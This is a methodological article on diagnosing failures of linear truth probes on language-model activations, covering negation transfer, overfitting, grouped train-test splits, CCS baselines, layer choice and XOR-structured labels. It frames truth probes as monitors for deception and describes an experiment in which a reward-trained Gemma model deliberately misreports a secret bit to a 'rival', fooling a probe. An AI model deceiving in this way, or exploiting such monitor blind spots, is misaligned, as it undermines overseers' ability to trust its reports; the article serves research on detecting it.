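# When linear probes on model activations fail to separate true and false statements: sentiment, dataset structure and diagnosis

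## Linear probes for truth and what counts as a failure

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing it. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced the method for image-recognition networks, where they fitted linear classifiers to the inner layers to predict what a picture showed. Much of the interest in probing language models has been in truth. If a probe can predict from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is true, it could flag false output even when the model represents the right answer, so researchers have proposed truth probes as monitors for deception.

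Such a probe can do very well on one set of statements and fail completely on a slight rewording of them. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a 32-layer open-weight model from Meta. They used 1,116 statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half of them true and half false. From layer 4 onwards, the probes separated new statements of the same form almost perfectly. But on negated versions, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes between layers 4 and 10 did worse than guessing, ranking nearly every false statement above nearly every true one.

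The reversal weakens in the middle layers and varies between models. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) lists published accuracies for probes trained on statements about cities and tested on negated ones. Accuracy is 0.75 for Llama-2-13B and 0.37 for Llama-2-70B, where chance is 0.50.

Poulis and colleagues measure success by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means chance performance and 0 means a fully reversed ranking. Accuracy, the share of correct labels, also depends on the threshold. If negation raises every score by the same large amount, the probe labels every statement true and its accuracy on balanced data drops to 50%, but its AUROC does not change.

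A misplaced threshold therefore cannot explain an AUROC near 0. Flipping the sign of every score changes an AUROC of *a* to 1 − *a*, as Jayabahu (2026) points out in *The Truth Was Never Gone*. A fully reversed probe has learned something closely related to truth, but with the wrong sign for the new data. Values just above 0.5 can also be misleading. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) counts any AUROC above 0.5 as successful transfer to negated statements, a criterion that a probe of little practical use could meet.

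### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of *d* numbers. In Llama-3-8B, *d* is 4,096. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them, and the running total is called the "residual stream" (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024, *Truth is Universal*). An activation is the vector in this stream at one layer and one token. Bürger and colleagues collected activations for about 45,000 statements in less than two hours on a single graphics card.

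Most truth probes use the last token of the statement, usually the full stop. In these models, the activations at each position depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the last position is the first that can reflect the whole statement. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) prompted Llama-2-13B to judge the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They then copied in activations, one position and layer at a time, from a run in which "Toronto" replaced "Chicago". Copying the activations at the end of the statement and at its full stop shifted the model's output towards "TRUE", which suggests that those activations contain information about the whole statement.

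Researchers agree less on which layer to probe. Bürger and colleagues chose layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, where the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. Poulis and colleagues found that this relative separation peaks at different layers for different tasks, and they recommend probing many layers.

### Probes that use labels

Let *h* be the activation for a statement and *y* its label, 1 for true and 0 for false. The most common linear probe is logistic regression:

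p = sigmoid(w·h + b), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector *w* holds one weight per coordinate of *h*, *b* is a constant, and *p* is the predicted probability that the statement is true. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise the average, over all training statements, of

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

This loss is small when *p* is near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones, and it grows without limit as *p* approaches the wrong extreme. With a threshold of *p* = 0.5, the probe divides activation space at the flat surface *w*·*h* + *b* = 0. The vector *w* is a candidate for the truth direction, a direction that separates true statements from false ones.

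A difference-of-means probe needs no optimisation. One averages the activations of the true statements, averages those of the false ones, and takes the difference:

w = mean(true) − mean(false)

Marks and Tegmark call this a "mass-mean" probe and give a reason to prefer it over logistic regression. Suppose activations also vary with some feature unrelated to truth, and the direction of that feature is not at right angles to the truth direction. Logistic regression tilts *w* away from the feature to reduce interference. This helps classification, but *w* no longer points along the direction in which truth varies.

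They tested this difference by adding directions found on city statements to Llama-2-13B's activations for false statements about Spanish vocabulary. They then measured how far the model's verdict moved towards its verdict for true statements, on a scale from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a full switch). The two types of probe classified the vocabulary statements about equally well, but the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic regression direction 0.13, which shows that probes with similar accuracy can find very different directions.

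Logistic regression and difference-of-means probes both need a gap between the mean activations of true and false statements. Marks and Tegmark cite a theorem by Nora Belrose and colleagues showing that if the two means are equal, the best linear predictor under any convex loss, including logistic loss, is a constant. The difference-of-means vector is then also zero. The activations may still encode truth non-linearly.

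### Probes without labels

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most. If the statements differ in little besides truth, the top components may separate true from false without any labels. Marks and Tegmark saw this in the two larger Llama-2 models on datasets built for the purpose. Clustering, which groups nearby activations, relies on a similar assumption. Neither method can distinguish truth from another feature that varies as much.

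*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which adds the logical constraint that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

1. Build contrast pairs. Take a question with two possible answers and complete it both ways. For the review "I loved this movie.", the prompt asks whether the sentiment is positive or negative; one copy ends with "positive" and the other with "negative". Exactly one of the two is true, and no label records which.
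2. Subtract the mean of each half. The two activations in a pair differ because the texts end in different answer words and because one text is true and the other false. To remove the effect of the answer word, subtract the average activation of all the "positive" copies from each "positive" copy, and do the same for the "negative" copies. Both halves then have a mean of zero.
3. Fit the probe. Write p⁺ and p⁻ for the probabilities that a linear probe with a sigmoid gives to the two copies. Minimise the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

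   consistency loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

   confidence loss = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

4. Combine the halves. The probability of the first answer is ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)], and the prediction is that answer if the result exceeds 0.5.

Take a pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2. The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01, the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the combined probability is 0.85. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything has a consistency loss of zero, but it pays 0.25 in confidence loss, and ruling out this empty solution was the stated purpose of the second term. (Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, found that it also pulls the probe towards directions of high variance.)

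Swapping the two probabilities leaves the total loss at 0.05, so the method sorts statements into two groups but does not identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both assignments and kept the higher accuracy. A CCS accuracy reported this way cannot fall below 50%, and a probe that gets every label wrong scores the same as a perfect one.

CCS was tested on six models and ten datasets, which covered six kinds of task: sentiment of film and product reviews, topics of news and encyclopedia texts, inference between sentences, story completion, reading questions and physical common sense. Its average accuracy was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after calibration and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. These averages exclude one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. The accuracy of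 CCS also varied about half as much between prompt wordings as that of the models' own answers.

When Burns and colleagues put a list of absurd answers before the question, the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. A probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% across the datasets. From this transfer, they concluded that models may have a representation of truth that does not depend on the task, and that CCS may approximately find it.

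### Two kinds of dataset

All ten of those datasets use prompt templates that present a text or question and then propose an answer, so "true" does not mean the same thing in them as in a list of plain facts.

A plain factual dataset consists of free-standing statements, such as "The city of Baghdad is in China", that a model needs stored knowledge to judge. For each large city in their dataset, Marks and Tegmark wrote one true and one false statement, choosing the false country with a probability equal to its share among the true statements. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been mostly true, and a probe could have scored well by detecting the country's name.

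The truth of these city statements still correlates at 0.85 with the log probability that Llama-2-70B assigns to them, so a probe that only detects likely text would also score well.

A template dataset wraps a claim around another text, as in "[film review] The sentiment of this review is positive." Here "true" means that the answer word fits the text, which can be judged from the review's tone without any other knowledge of the world. The label applies to the review and the answer word together, since neither counts as true or false on its own here. Marks and Tegmark exclude such material from their study, and they don't count even "What country is Paris in? France" as a true or false statement.

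Probes can score highly on both factual statements and reviews. Schouten and Bloem ran CCS on Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points per dataset. Using activations from the answer token, they obtained average accuracies of 99% on city statements, 93% on Amazon reviews and 87% on film reviews. High accuracy on the reviews is evidence about judging whether a word fits a text. A separate test is needed to show whether the same direction also separates true from false statements about geography.

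### Four ways to fail

*No separation in training* means a probe cannot separate true from false statements even on the examples used to fit it. A difference-of-means probe fails this way when true and false statements have the same mean activation. CCS can also fail this way because it has no labels to memorise. Schouten and Bloem measured an average accuracy of 54% for CCS on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another.

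*Separation in training only* means that the probe fits its training examples but scores at about chance on new examples from the same dataset. Linear probes are prone to this because they have so many weights. Poulis and colleagues had 700 training equations per arithmetic task and 4,096 coordinates per activation, so a probe could fit almost any labelling, even a random one, unless the training procedure restrained the weights. For equations with three operations, in a prompt that asks whether the equation is correct, they report an AUROC of 0.59 on held-out examples. This result is consistent with either of the failures described so far, and the training score is needed to tell which one occurred.

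*Separation that does not carry over*, the city probe's failure, means that a probe scores well on held-out data of the same form but poorly on another topic, sentence form or prompt. The new activations may still contain the information needed to separate true from false statements. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements that count cities in a list of two ("Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille"). It reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82.

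*Separation by a feature other than truth* is harder to detect because the probe can still score perfectly. It uses a confounder, a feature that correlates with truth in the training data, and the failure stays hidden as long as the test data have the same correlation. One sign of this failure is that the probe ranks false statements above true ones on other data.

In Jayabahu's experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and a version of Google's Gemma-2-9B, trained by reward, reports it correctly to an "ally" and falsely to a "rival". On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the task prescribes are always equal, so a probe fitted only on those trials could learn to predict either one. On rival trials, that probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006 at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 on the same activations,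 so the true bit was still linearly recoverable. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples, including labelled rival trials, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from using data in which the true bit and the prescribed answer differ.

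## Find out whether the result is at chance, below chance or good only in training

A poor score can come from the probe, the train-test split, the choice of layer and token, or the model itself. Comparing training accuracy with held-out accuracy, and both with results from a run on randomly shuffled labels, narrows down the cause.

### Training accuracy is weak evidence

A linear probe on activations with *d* coordinates has *d* + 1 adjustable numbers: the weights *w* and the constant *b*. Suppose each of *n* training statements gets a target score *t*, +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false. Hitting every target means solving *n* equations of the form

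w·h + b = t

in *d* + 1 unknowns. If *n* is at most *d* + 1 and the activations are in general position, a solution exists for any choice of targets. (General position rules out coincidences such as three points on one line or four on one plane.) A flat boundary can therefore separate *d* + 1 such points under any labelling whatever.

In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many labellings of *n* points in general position a flat boundary can produce:

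C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d)]

For *n* points in general position in *d* dimensions, a linear boundary can produce all 2ⁿ labellings when *n* ≤ *d* + 1. In a plane, it can produce all 8 labellings of three points, but only 14 of the 16 labellings of four. If the four points form a square, the two missing labellings are those that give one pair of diagonally opposite corners one label and the other pair the other label. At *n* = 2(*d* + 1), the boundary can still produce exactly half of all labellings.

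Truth probes often fall well within this limit. For example, using 80% of a dataset of 1,500 statements about cities and their 1,500 negations gives 2,400 training statements, while an activation in Llama-2-13B has 5,120 coordinates. If the activations are in general position, a linear boundary can perfectly separate the training statements whether their labels are real or assigned by coin toss. Even with 10,242 training statements, coin-toss labels would have a 50% chance of being separable.

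A difference-of-means probe also fits chance patterns in its training data, even though it does not search for a boundary, because each training activation contributes to the mean of its own class. If activations varied equally in all directions, its training accuracy on coin-toss labels would be roughly Φ(√(d/n)), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. This is about 93% for the numbers above. Real activations vary mostly along fewer directions, so the figure should be lower in practice.

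Refitting the probe on shuffled labels directly measures how well it can fit labels unrelated to truth. If training accuracy is 100% with both the real and the shuffled labels, it carries no information about truth, and only the held-out score is informative.

### When training accuracy is low as well

Since almost any labelling is separable at these sizes, a supervised probe that cannot fit its own training data needs an explanation.

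Regularisation may be keeping training accuracy low. Training usually adds a penalty λ‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small. If λ is large, *w* stays close to zero and the probe gives every statement a probability near the share of true statements in the training data. A quick test is to lower λ by a factor of ten at a time. If training accuracy rises, the penalty was holding it down, although accuracy on held-out statements may not improve.

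The probe may also be reading the wrong token. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in the United States" have identical activations up to and including the word "in". A probe that reads that position gets the same vector for both statements, so it can't classify more than one of them correctly. An indexing error of one or two places can cause this, and so can reading a padding token (filler that brings short texts up to a common length). Printing the token at the chosen position for a few dozen statements will catch both mistakes.

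Finally, the activations may be nearly identical even at the right token. Before the first layer of a Llama model, the full stop has the same vector in every statement, and a few layers later the differences may still be small. If two activations with opposite labels are a distance ε apart, a probe that scores them +1 and −1 needs a weight vector w of length at least 2/ε. For ε = 0.01, the length is at least 200 and the penalty λ‖w‖² is at least 40,000λ, so even a small λ prevents the probe from fitting both labels this way. Rescaling the activations so that each coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 often helps.

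### How far from 50% chance can reach

With balanced classes, the accuracy of guessing on *n* independent test statements has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. For the 600 held-out city statements this is 2 percentage points, so guessing will score between 46% and 54% about 95% of the time. With 40 test statements the range is about 35% to 65%. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers*, a guide for psychiatric brain imaging, cites tests on small datasets in which classifiers reached 70% accuracy on two classes even though the labels were uninformative.

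Pairing statements with their negations widens the range further, because the two are not independent trials: 600 statements may count as only 300. Choosing the best layer by test score also raises the accuracy expected by chance. If the scores at 32 layers were independent guesses on 600 statements, the best of them would average about 54%. Neighbouring layers give similar scores, so the actual increase is smaller, but not zero.

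A permutation test addresses both. It repeats the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on shuffled labels, perhaps 1,000 times, and counts how often the shuffled runs do at least as well as the real one. If the data pair each statement with its negation, the shuffle should randomly swap or keep the two labels within each pair, so that every pair still has one true and one false statement.

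### Accuracy well below 50%

Held-out accuracy can also fall far below chance, even when the training and test statements come from the same dataset. This happened with a logistic regression probe on the 3,000 city statements, using activations from a copy of Llama-2-13B after shuffling the weights had destroyed whatever the model had learned. One would expect accuracy of about 50% in this case. If the training and test data had been large independent samples, a probe that found no signal would have predicted the more common class, which is right at least half the time.

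The likely cause of the below-chance accuracy is the random 80/20 split. Suppose the dataset has ten statements about India, five of them true, and the split puts all five true statements and three of the false ones in the training data. The rule "India means true" is right for five of the eight training statements, so training can lead a probe to learn it. The two remaining statements are both false, so the rule gets both wrong.

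This happens systematically because the full dataset contains equal numbers of true and false statements about India, so any surplus of true ones in training leaves an equal surplus of false ones for the test. If two of the ten statements go to the test set at random, both have the same label in 4 cases out of 9, and the majority rule then scores 0%. In the other 5 cases, the training data are balanced and any fixed answer scores 50%, so the average score is 28%.

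Negations strengthen the effect. "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is not in France" share nearly all their words and have opposite labels. A random test statement has an 80% chance of having its partner in the training data. A probe that memorised cities and countries and ignored the word "not" would give the test statement its partner's label and be wrong each time. It would be at chance on the other 20%, so its overall accuracy would be 10%.

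Adding a negation for every statement is sensible because it ensures that no city or country name correlates with truth in the dataset as a whole. But the random split then breaks that balance in opposite directions in the training and test sets.

A follow-up used 10,000 inputs made from random text, and the very low scores did not return. This fits the explanation, but the new data differed from the old in size and structure, so the result does not isolate the effect of the split.

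#### The same problem in brain imaging

Researchers who try to read mental states from brain scans have seen below-chance accuracies for years. Görgen, Hebart and colleagues (2017), in *The Same Analysis Approach*, give an example small enough to check by hand. An experiment has four runs, each with one trial of condition A and one of condition B. A comes first in runs 1 and 2, and B comes first in runs 3 and 4. The measurement depends only on trial order, and is 10 in the first trial of each run and 20 in the second. Over the four runs, A and B both average 15, and a standard *t*-test correctly finds no difference.

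Suppose we train a classifier on runs 2 to 4 and test it on run 1. In the training runs, A has the values 10, 20 and 20, and B has 20, 10 and 10, so the classifier learns that high values mean A. In run 1, A is 10 and B is 20, so both predictions are wrong. The same happens whichever run is left out, so the accuracy is 0%.

Randomising the order of trials does not reliably fix the problem. In Görgen and colleagues' simulations, it brought average accuracy to 50%, but three-eighths of individual experiments scored 0%, half scored 75% and one-eighth scored 100%. Holding out two runs with opposite trial orders for testing gave exactly 50% every time, because each test set was then balanced too.

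A similar imbalance can arise from the labels alone. Leave-one-out testing trains on all items but one, tests on the missing item and repeats this for every item. With 50 true and 50 false statements, removing a true one leaves 49 true out of 99, and removing a false one leaves 50. A classifier that only predicts the training average will therefore score every false statement slightly higher than every true one, giving an AUROC of 0. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, ran ordinary classifiers on random features with random labels. Logistic regression averaged an AUROC of 0.23, where a fair test would give 0.5. Random forests, whose predictions stayed less close to the training average, scored 0.48. Testing on five items at a time restored 0.5, provided every group of five had the same mix of labels as the whole dataset.

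In a single 80/20 split, all test statements share one training average, so this bias cannot change their ranking. The India effect differs from word to word, so it can still change the ranking.

A score below 50% can have causes other than the split. Görgen and colleagues also mention "anti-learning", a property of certain datasets that makes many classifiers do worse than chance under any validation scheme. A confounder can also make a probe rank false statements above true ones when it is tested on another dataset, as happened when the city probe from Llama-3.1-8B was tested on negated statements.

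#### The remedy: a grouped split

A grouped split puts all related statements in the same set, either training or test. For the city data, the smallest useful group is a statement and its negation. Each group then contributes one true and one false statement for every city and country it names. If the ten statements about India form five such pairs and one pair goes to the test set, four true and four false statements remain for training. The rule "India means true" is right for half the statements in each set, so it has no advantage in training.

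It's better still to keep all statements about a city on the same side of the split. Grouping by city and country at the same time doesn't work, because statements like "Chicago is in Canada" link the Chicago statements to the Canada statements, and these links soon join every statement into one large group. Instead, you can run one split by city and another by country, and compare the scores.

Sampling the training and test sets independently, with replacement, would also remove the negative link between them, but the same statement could then appear in both and raise the score. Errors that raise the score are easier to overlook because the result looks good. *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography* (2025) compared confounded and unconfounded ways of testing brain-wave classifiers, and every model's mean accuracy was higher under the confounded procedure. The corresponding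 mistake with truth probes is to include paraphrases with the same label in both the training and test sets.

One can check a split without any activations. Görgen and colleagues recommend running the same analysis on the design variables. Here, the probe would be given only a list of zeros and ones marking which country each statement names, with the labels and split unchanged. Accuracy should be about 50%. If it is 25%, the split is at fault, and flipping the probe's predictions to get 75% would only exploit the error.

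### What a random probe scores

Methods such as CCS keep the better of a probe's two signs, so 50% is the lowest possible score and a probe can do much better by chance. This makes 50% the wrong baseline for them, even with a sound split. On UnifiedQA and GPT-J, untrained CCS probes with random weights score high on datasets where a supervised probe reaches 90% or more. Trained CCS probes do better than random ones, but not by a huge margin.

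A short calculation shows how this is possible. Let *r* be half the distance between the mean activations of the two classes, divided by their total spread (the square root of the variances within a class, summed over all coordinates). If the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the threshold lies midway between the classes, a random direction with the better of its two signs has an average accuracy of about

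½ + arctan(r)/π

For *r* = 0.1 this is 53%, and for *r* = 1 it is 75%. Contrast pairs make *r* large. The two halves contain the same review or question, so most of what the activations encode about that text cancels when the probe compares them. The remainder reflects the difference between the two answers, and even a random direction picks up some of it.

The baseline for CCS should therefore be the distribution of scores from many random probes, under the same sign rule. A trained probe that scores 78% would be little better than a random one if random probes average 75%, but much better if they average 53%.

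Supervised probes need a version of this test when they are applied to a new dataset. Without the choice of sign, random directions average 50% accuracy, but individual accuracies vary widely if *r* is large. At *r* = 1, half of the directions score above 75% or below 25%. A probe that transfers with 70% accuracy may then be no better than a random direction, however many test statements there are.

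### Layer and token

If the split is sound and the score is still at chance, the next thing to check is the layer. Recent studies have found that early layers are a poor choice. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) tested four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Probe accuracy was usually low in the early layers and often peaked in the middle ones. They also compared the truth direction for a claim on its own with the direction for the same claim after a relevant passage. The two directions were nearly at right angles in the early layers. They were most closely aligned around layer 15 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Nemo-12B, and between layers 20 and 25 in the smaller Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B. A layer number that works for one model may therefore not work for another, and a probe trained on statements alone should be retested before it is used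 on text with context.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, place the signal somewhat deeper, between half and three quarters of the way through 16 open-weight models. In a 32-layer model that would be layers 16 to 24, whereas Bürger and colleagues settled on layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. Much of the disagreement comes from how Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad measure depth. They add up probe performance from the first layer onwards and report the layer at which the sum reaches half its total. If performance rises early and stays high, that layer comes well after the peak. Llama-3-8B seems to behave this way. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, separated true from false statements about people's languages with over 95% accuracy in all of the model's middle and late layers, with a peak at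 layer 11.

The safe procedure is to probe every layer, choose one on a separate validation set with its own groups, and evaluate that layer once on the test set.

The end of the statement is a reasonable default for which token to probe. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad built a probe that takes the activations of all tokens and learns which ones carry the signal. It most often selected the last two positions, for both true and false statements. On city statements, the token just before the full stop did slightly better than the full stop itself, which makes sense because the claim is complete once the country is named. Longer answers spread the signal over more tokens. "Coronary heart disease" takes four in Gemma's vocabulary ("coron", "ary", "heart" and "disease"), and a model may have enough information to judge the claim after the third.

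Text after the claim makes the problem worse. When a distracting suffix follows the answer, CCS on GPT-J does much better in earlier layers than in the last one. This may be because the last layer mostly holds what the model needs to predict the next token, and the truth of the answer may not help predict what comes after an unrelated suffix. But supervised logistic regression does well even at the last layer, so the information is still there.

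### Whether the model has the answers

A probe can also be at chance because the model does not know whether the statements are true. The labels come from atlases and dictionaries, and a given model may not have stored the same facts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore argue for a third class, "neither", to cover statements that a model has no grounds to accept or reject.

To create "neither" statements, the researchers invented names with a program that imitates the letter sequences of real ones, and produced statements such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". They then let a difference-of-means probe abstain by labelling a statement "neither" if its score fell outside the range typical of a separate set of true and false statements. On word definitions with the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, the probe recognised only 7% of the "neither" statements and classified nearly all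 the rest as true or false. High accuracy on true and false statements therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe will respond sensibly to a claim that wasn't in the model's training data.

Their own three-class probe recognised almost all of the "neither" statements in the same test. Part of that success may have little to do with truth, because the component that detects "neither" may be detecting unfamiliar words. It often works in early layers, and it sometimes responds to a name like "Staakess" before the sentence has made any claim. Moniliasis, a real disease, is a more telling case. In Llama-3-8B, the probe placed statements that mention it close to the invented ones. Those statements are correctly labelled "true" or "false", but the model probably has no basis for either label.

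Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) turned this into a test of how firmly the data determine a probe in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*. They trained a probe to separate true statements from everything else, then retrained it on the same activations with the invented statements relabelled as true. They counted how many genuinely true statements the second probe classified differently, over the same 16 models.

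| Statements | Invented names relabelled as true | Fictional statements relabelled as true |
|---|---|---|
| City locations | 4.8% changed | 1.1% changed |
| Medical uses of drugs | 12.2% changed | 1.3% changed |
| Word definitions | 40.6% changed | 8.2% changed |

For word definitions, most of the change came from true statements, a third of which lost the label "true" even though that class had become wider. The datasets are not quite comparable, because invented definitions outnumber true ones by 3,500 to 2,469, while the cities dataset has fewer invented statements than true ones. The number of statements alone can't explain the result, though, because the set of definitions also has 2,448 fictional statements, such as "Snozzberry is a type of a berry", and relabelling those changed only 8.2% of predictions. Dies and colleagues conclude that familiarity matters most, since fictional worlds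 appear in the models' training data and the models separate them from facts. For diagnosis, a high rate of change is a sign that the direction depends heavily on what else is in the training set.

The direct way to test a model's knowledge is to prompt it with questions. If its answers are at chance, a probe at chance on the same material needs no further explanation. Otherwise, one can restrict the dataset to statements the model classifies correctly under several wordings of the prompt, since its answers depend on the wording. When Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad prompted the chat version of Qwen-2.5-14B, it labelled about a third of the true word definitions false, although their probe separated true from false definitions well.

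Even a model that has memorised the facts may not represent truth linearly. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences that paired two subjects with two attributes, where either both attributes were correct or both were random. A one-layer model trained on 99% correct sequences had memorised the facts within 1,000 batches, but a linear probe could not distinguish correct from random sequences until about batch 7,500, when linear separation appeared abruptly. The separation helps the model predict the second attribute, because a wrong first attribute is a sign that the second will be wrong too. When every training sequence was correct, the separation had no such benefit and did not appear.

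Large models show the same order less clearly. Ravfogel and colleagues used published training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B, an open model, to probe whether the statements in a prompt were true or false. After 10,000 steps, the model completed 55% of the facts correctly and the probe's AUROC was 0.67. At the end of training, after 143,000 steps, the figures were 88% and 0.83. The two rose together for much of training, so memorising facts and encoding truth were not clearly separate stages. Before any training, the AUROC was 0.38. Random weights hold no facts, so a value that far from 0.5 most likely reflects the sample or the split, which suggests some caution about small differences between the other checkpoints.

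The explanation for a chance result depends on whether the model itself answers correctly. If it doesn't, the dataset is too hard for the model. If it does, and no layer or token gives a usable probe, truth may not be linearly available in that model, or the label may combine two features in a way that no single direction captures.

### From symptom to next check

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next check |
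|---|---|---|
| Training near 100%, held-out near 50% | More coordinates than statements, so the probe fits accidents | Refit on shuffled labels; add statements or strengthen the penalty |
| Training accuracy low too | Strong penalty, wrong token or near-identical activations | Lower λ; print the token; rescale the activations |
| Held-out far below 50% on the same dataset | Related statements with opposite labels on both sides of the split | Use a grouped split; run the split on country names alone |
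| CCS well above 50% | Possibly only the choice of sign | Compare with many random probes |
| At chance in some layers or positions only | Signal absent or weak at that place | Probe all layers and the last few tokens; choose on validation data |
| At chance everywhere, model answers wrongly | Model lacks the facts | Keep only statements it judges correctly under several wordings |
| At chance everywhere, model answers correctly | No linear truth encoding, or a label that combines two features | Test whether the label depends on both sentiment and answer word |

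## Check whether the label combines sentiment with the answer word

A linear probe can be at chance on a sentiment template even when the activations clearly encode both the tone of the review and the answer word that follows it. Neither of these predicts the label alone. Write *s* = +1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one, and *a* = +1 if the answer word is "positive" and −1 if it is "negative". The completed text is true when the two agree. With *t* = +1 for true and −1 for false, this means

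t = s·a

| Review | Answer word | s | a | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I loved this movie. | positive | +1 | +1 | +1 (true) |
| I loved this movie. | negative | +1 | −1 | −1 (false) |
| I hated this movie. | positive | −1 | +1 | −1 (false) |
| I hated this movie. | negative | −1 | −1 | +1 (true) |

The text is false when the review is positive or the answer word is "positive", but not both. Falsehood is therefore the exclusive-or (XOR) of two yes-no features. Flipping the sign of a probe for falsehood gives a probe for truth, so the same analysis covers both.

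Other answer words give the label the same structure. Burns and colleagues used "Yes" and "No" for generic tasks, and "Is this review positive? Yes" is also true when *s* and *a* agree. If some prompts ask "Is this review negative?" instead, the label becomes the product of the signs of the review, the question and the answer. Mixing the two templates in one dataset makes the label harder for a linear probe to find.

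### The failure in four points

Ignoring a constant that the probe's threshold can absorb, we can write the activation at the probed token as

h = s·u + a·v + s·a·w + noise

where the noise averages to zero in each of the four cases. The vector *u* captures the effect of the review's sentiment, *v* that of the answer word, and *w* whatever depends on the combination. This form assumes nothing about the average activations, because a constant and three vectors can reproduce any four averages. Since *w* now has this meaning, let *q* stand for the weights of a probe, which gives a statement the score *q*·*h* + *b*.

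If all four cases are equally common, the two kinds of true text have average activations *u* + *v* + *w* and −*u* − *v* + *w*, so

mean(true) = w

mean(false) = −w

A difference-of-means probe therefore points along 2*w*, however large *u* and *v* are. If *w* = 0, the two means are equal and the probe has no direction.

For example, suppose *w* = 0, *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0, 1), with no noise. The true texts then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the false ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each class occupies two diagonally opposite corners of a square, so no straight line can separate them.

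Logistic regression does best here with zero weights. With *b* = 0, the two true corners get opposite scores, *z* and −*z*, and their combined loss is

log(1 + e^(−z)) + log(1 + e^z)

This sum is smallest at *z* = 0, because raising the score of one true corner reduces the loss there by less than it increases the loss at the other. The same holds for the false corners. Only *q* = 0 gives all four corners a score of zero, and the average loss is then log 2, about 0.693. A non-zero *b* increases the loss, so the fitted probe assigns a probability of 0.5 to every statement.

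A hand-picked line can still classify three of the four corners correctly. With *q* = (1, 1) and *b* = −1, the true corner (1, 1) scores +1, both false corners score −1, and the other true corner scores −3. The accuracy is 75%, but the large error on that last corner raises the average loss to 0.997, well above the 0.693 from scoring every corner 0. Logistic regression minimizes average loss, so it would not produce this line. The AUROC is only 0.5, since one true corner scores above both false ones and the other scores below both.

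When *w* = 0 and the cells are equally large with the same noise distribution, no linear probe can exceed 75% accuracy. The limit is higher if the cells are unequal. For example, if 60% of the reviews are positive and each review appears with both answer words, a line that misclassifies only one of the smaller cells is right 80% of the time. The difference-of-means vector is then 0.4*v* instead of zero. It points in the answer-word direction, and a probe that calls every text ending in "positive" true is right 60% of the time.

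### The general result

The four corners illustrate a theorem that Nora Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023). Every class has the same mean activation if and only if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor under any convex loss. The class means are equal exactly when every coordinate of the activation has zero covariance with the label.

One half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality. The loss for a true statement is a convex function of its score, so the average loss over the true statements is at least the loss at their average score. The same holds for false statements. If both groups have mean activation *m*, both average scores are *q*·*m* + *b*, so the probe can't have a lower loss than one that gives every statement that score.

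For the converse, start from the best constant predictor in logistic regression, which gives every statement the probability π, the share of true statements. The slope of the average loss with respect to the weights *q* is

π(1 − π) × [mean(false) − mean(true)]

If the means differ, moving *q* slightly from zero in the direction of mean(true) − mean(false) lowers the loss, so zero weights can be optimal only if the means are equal.

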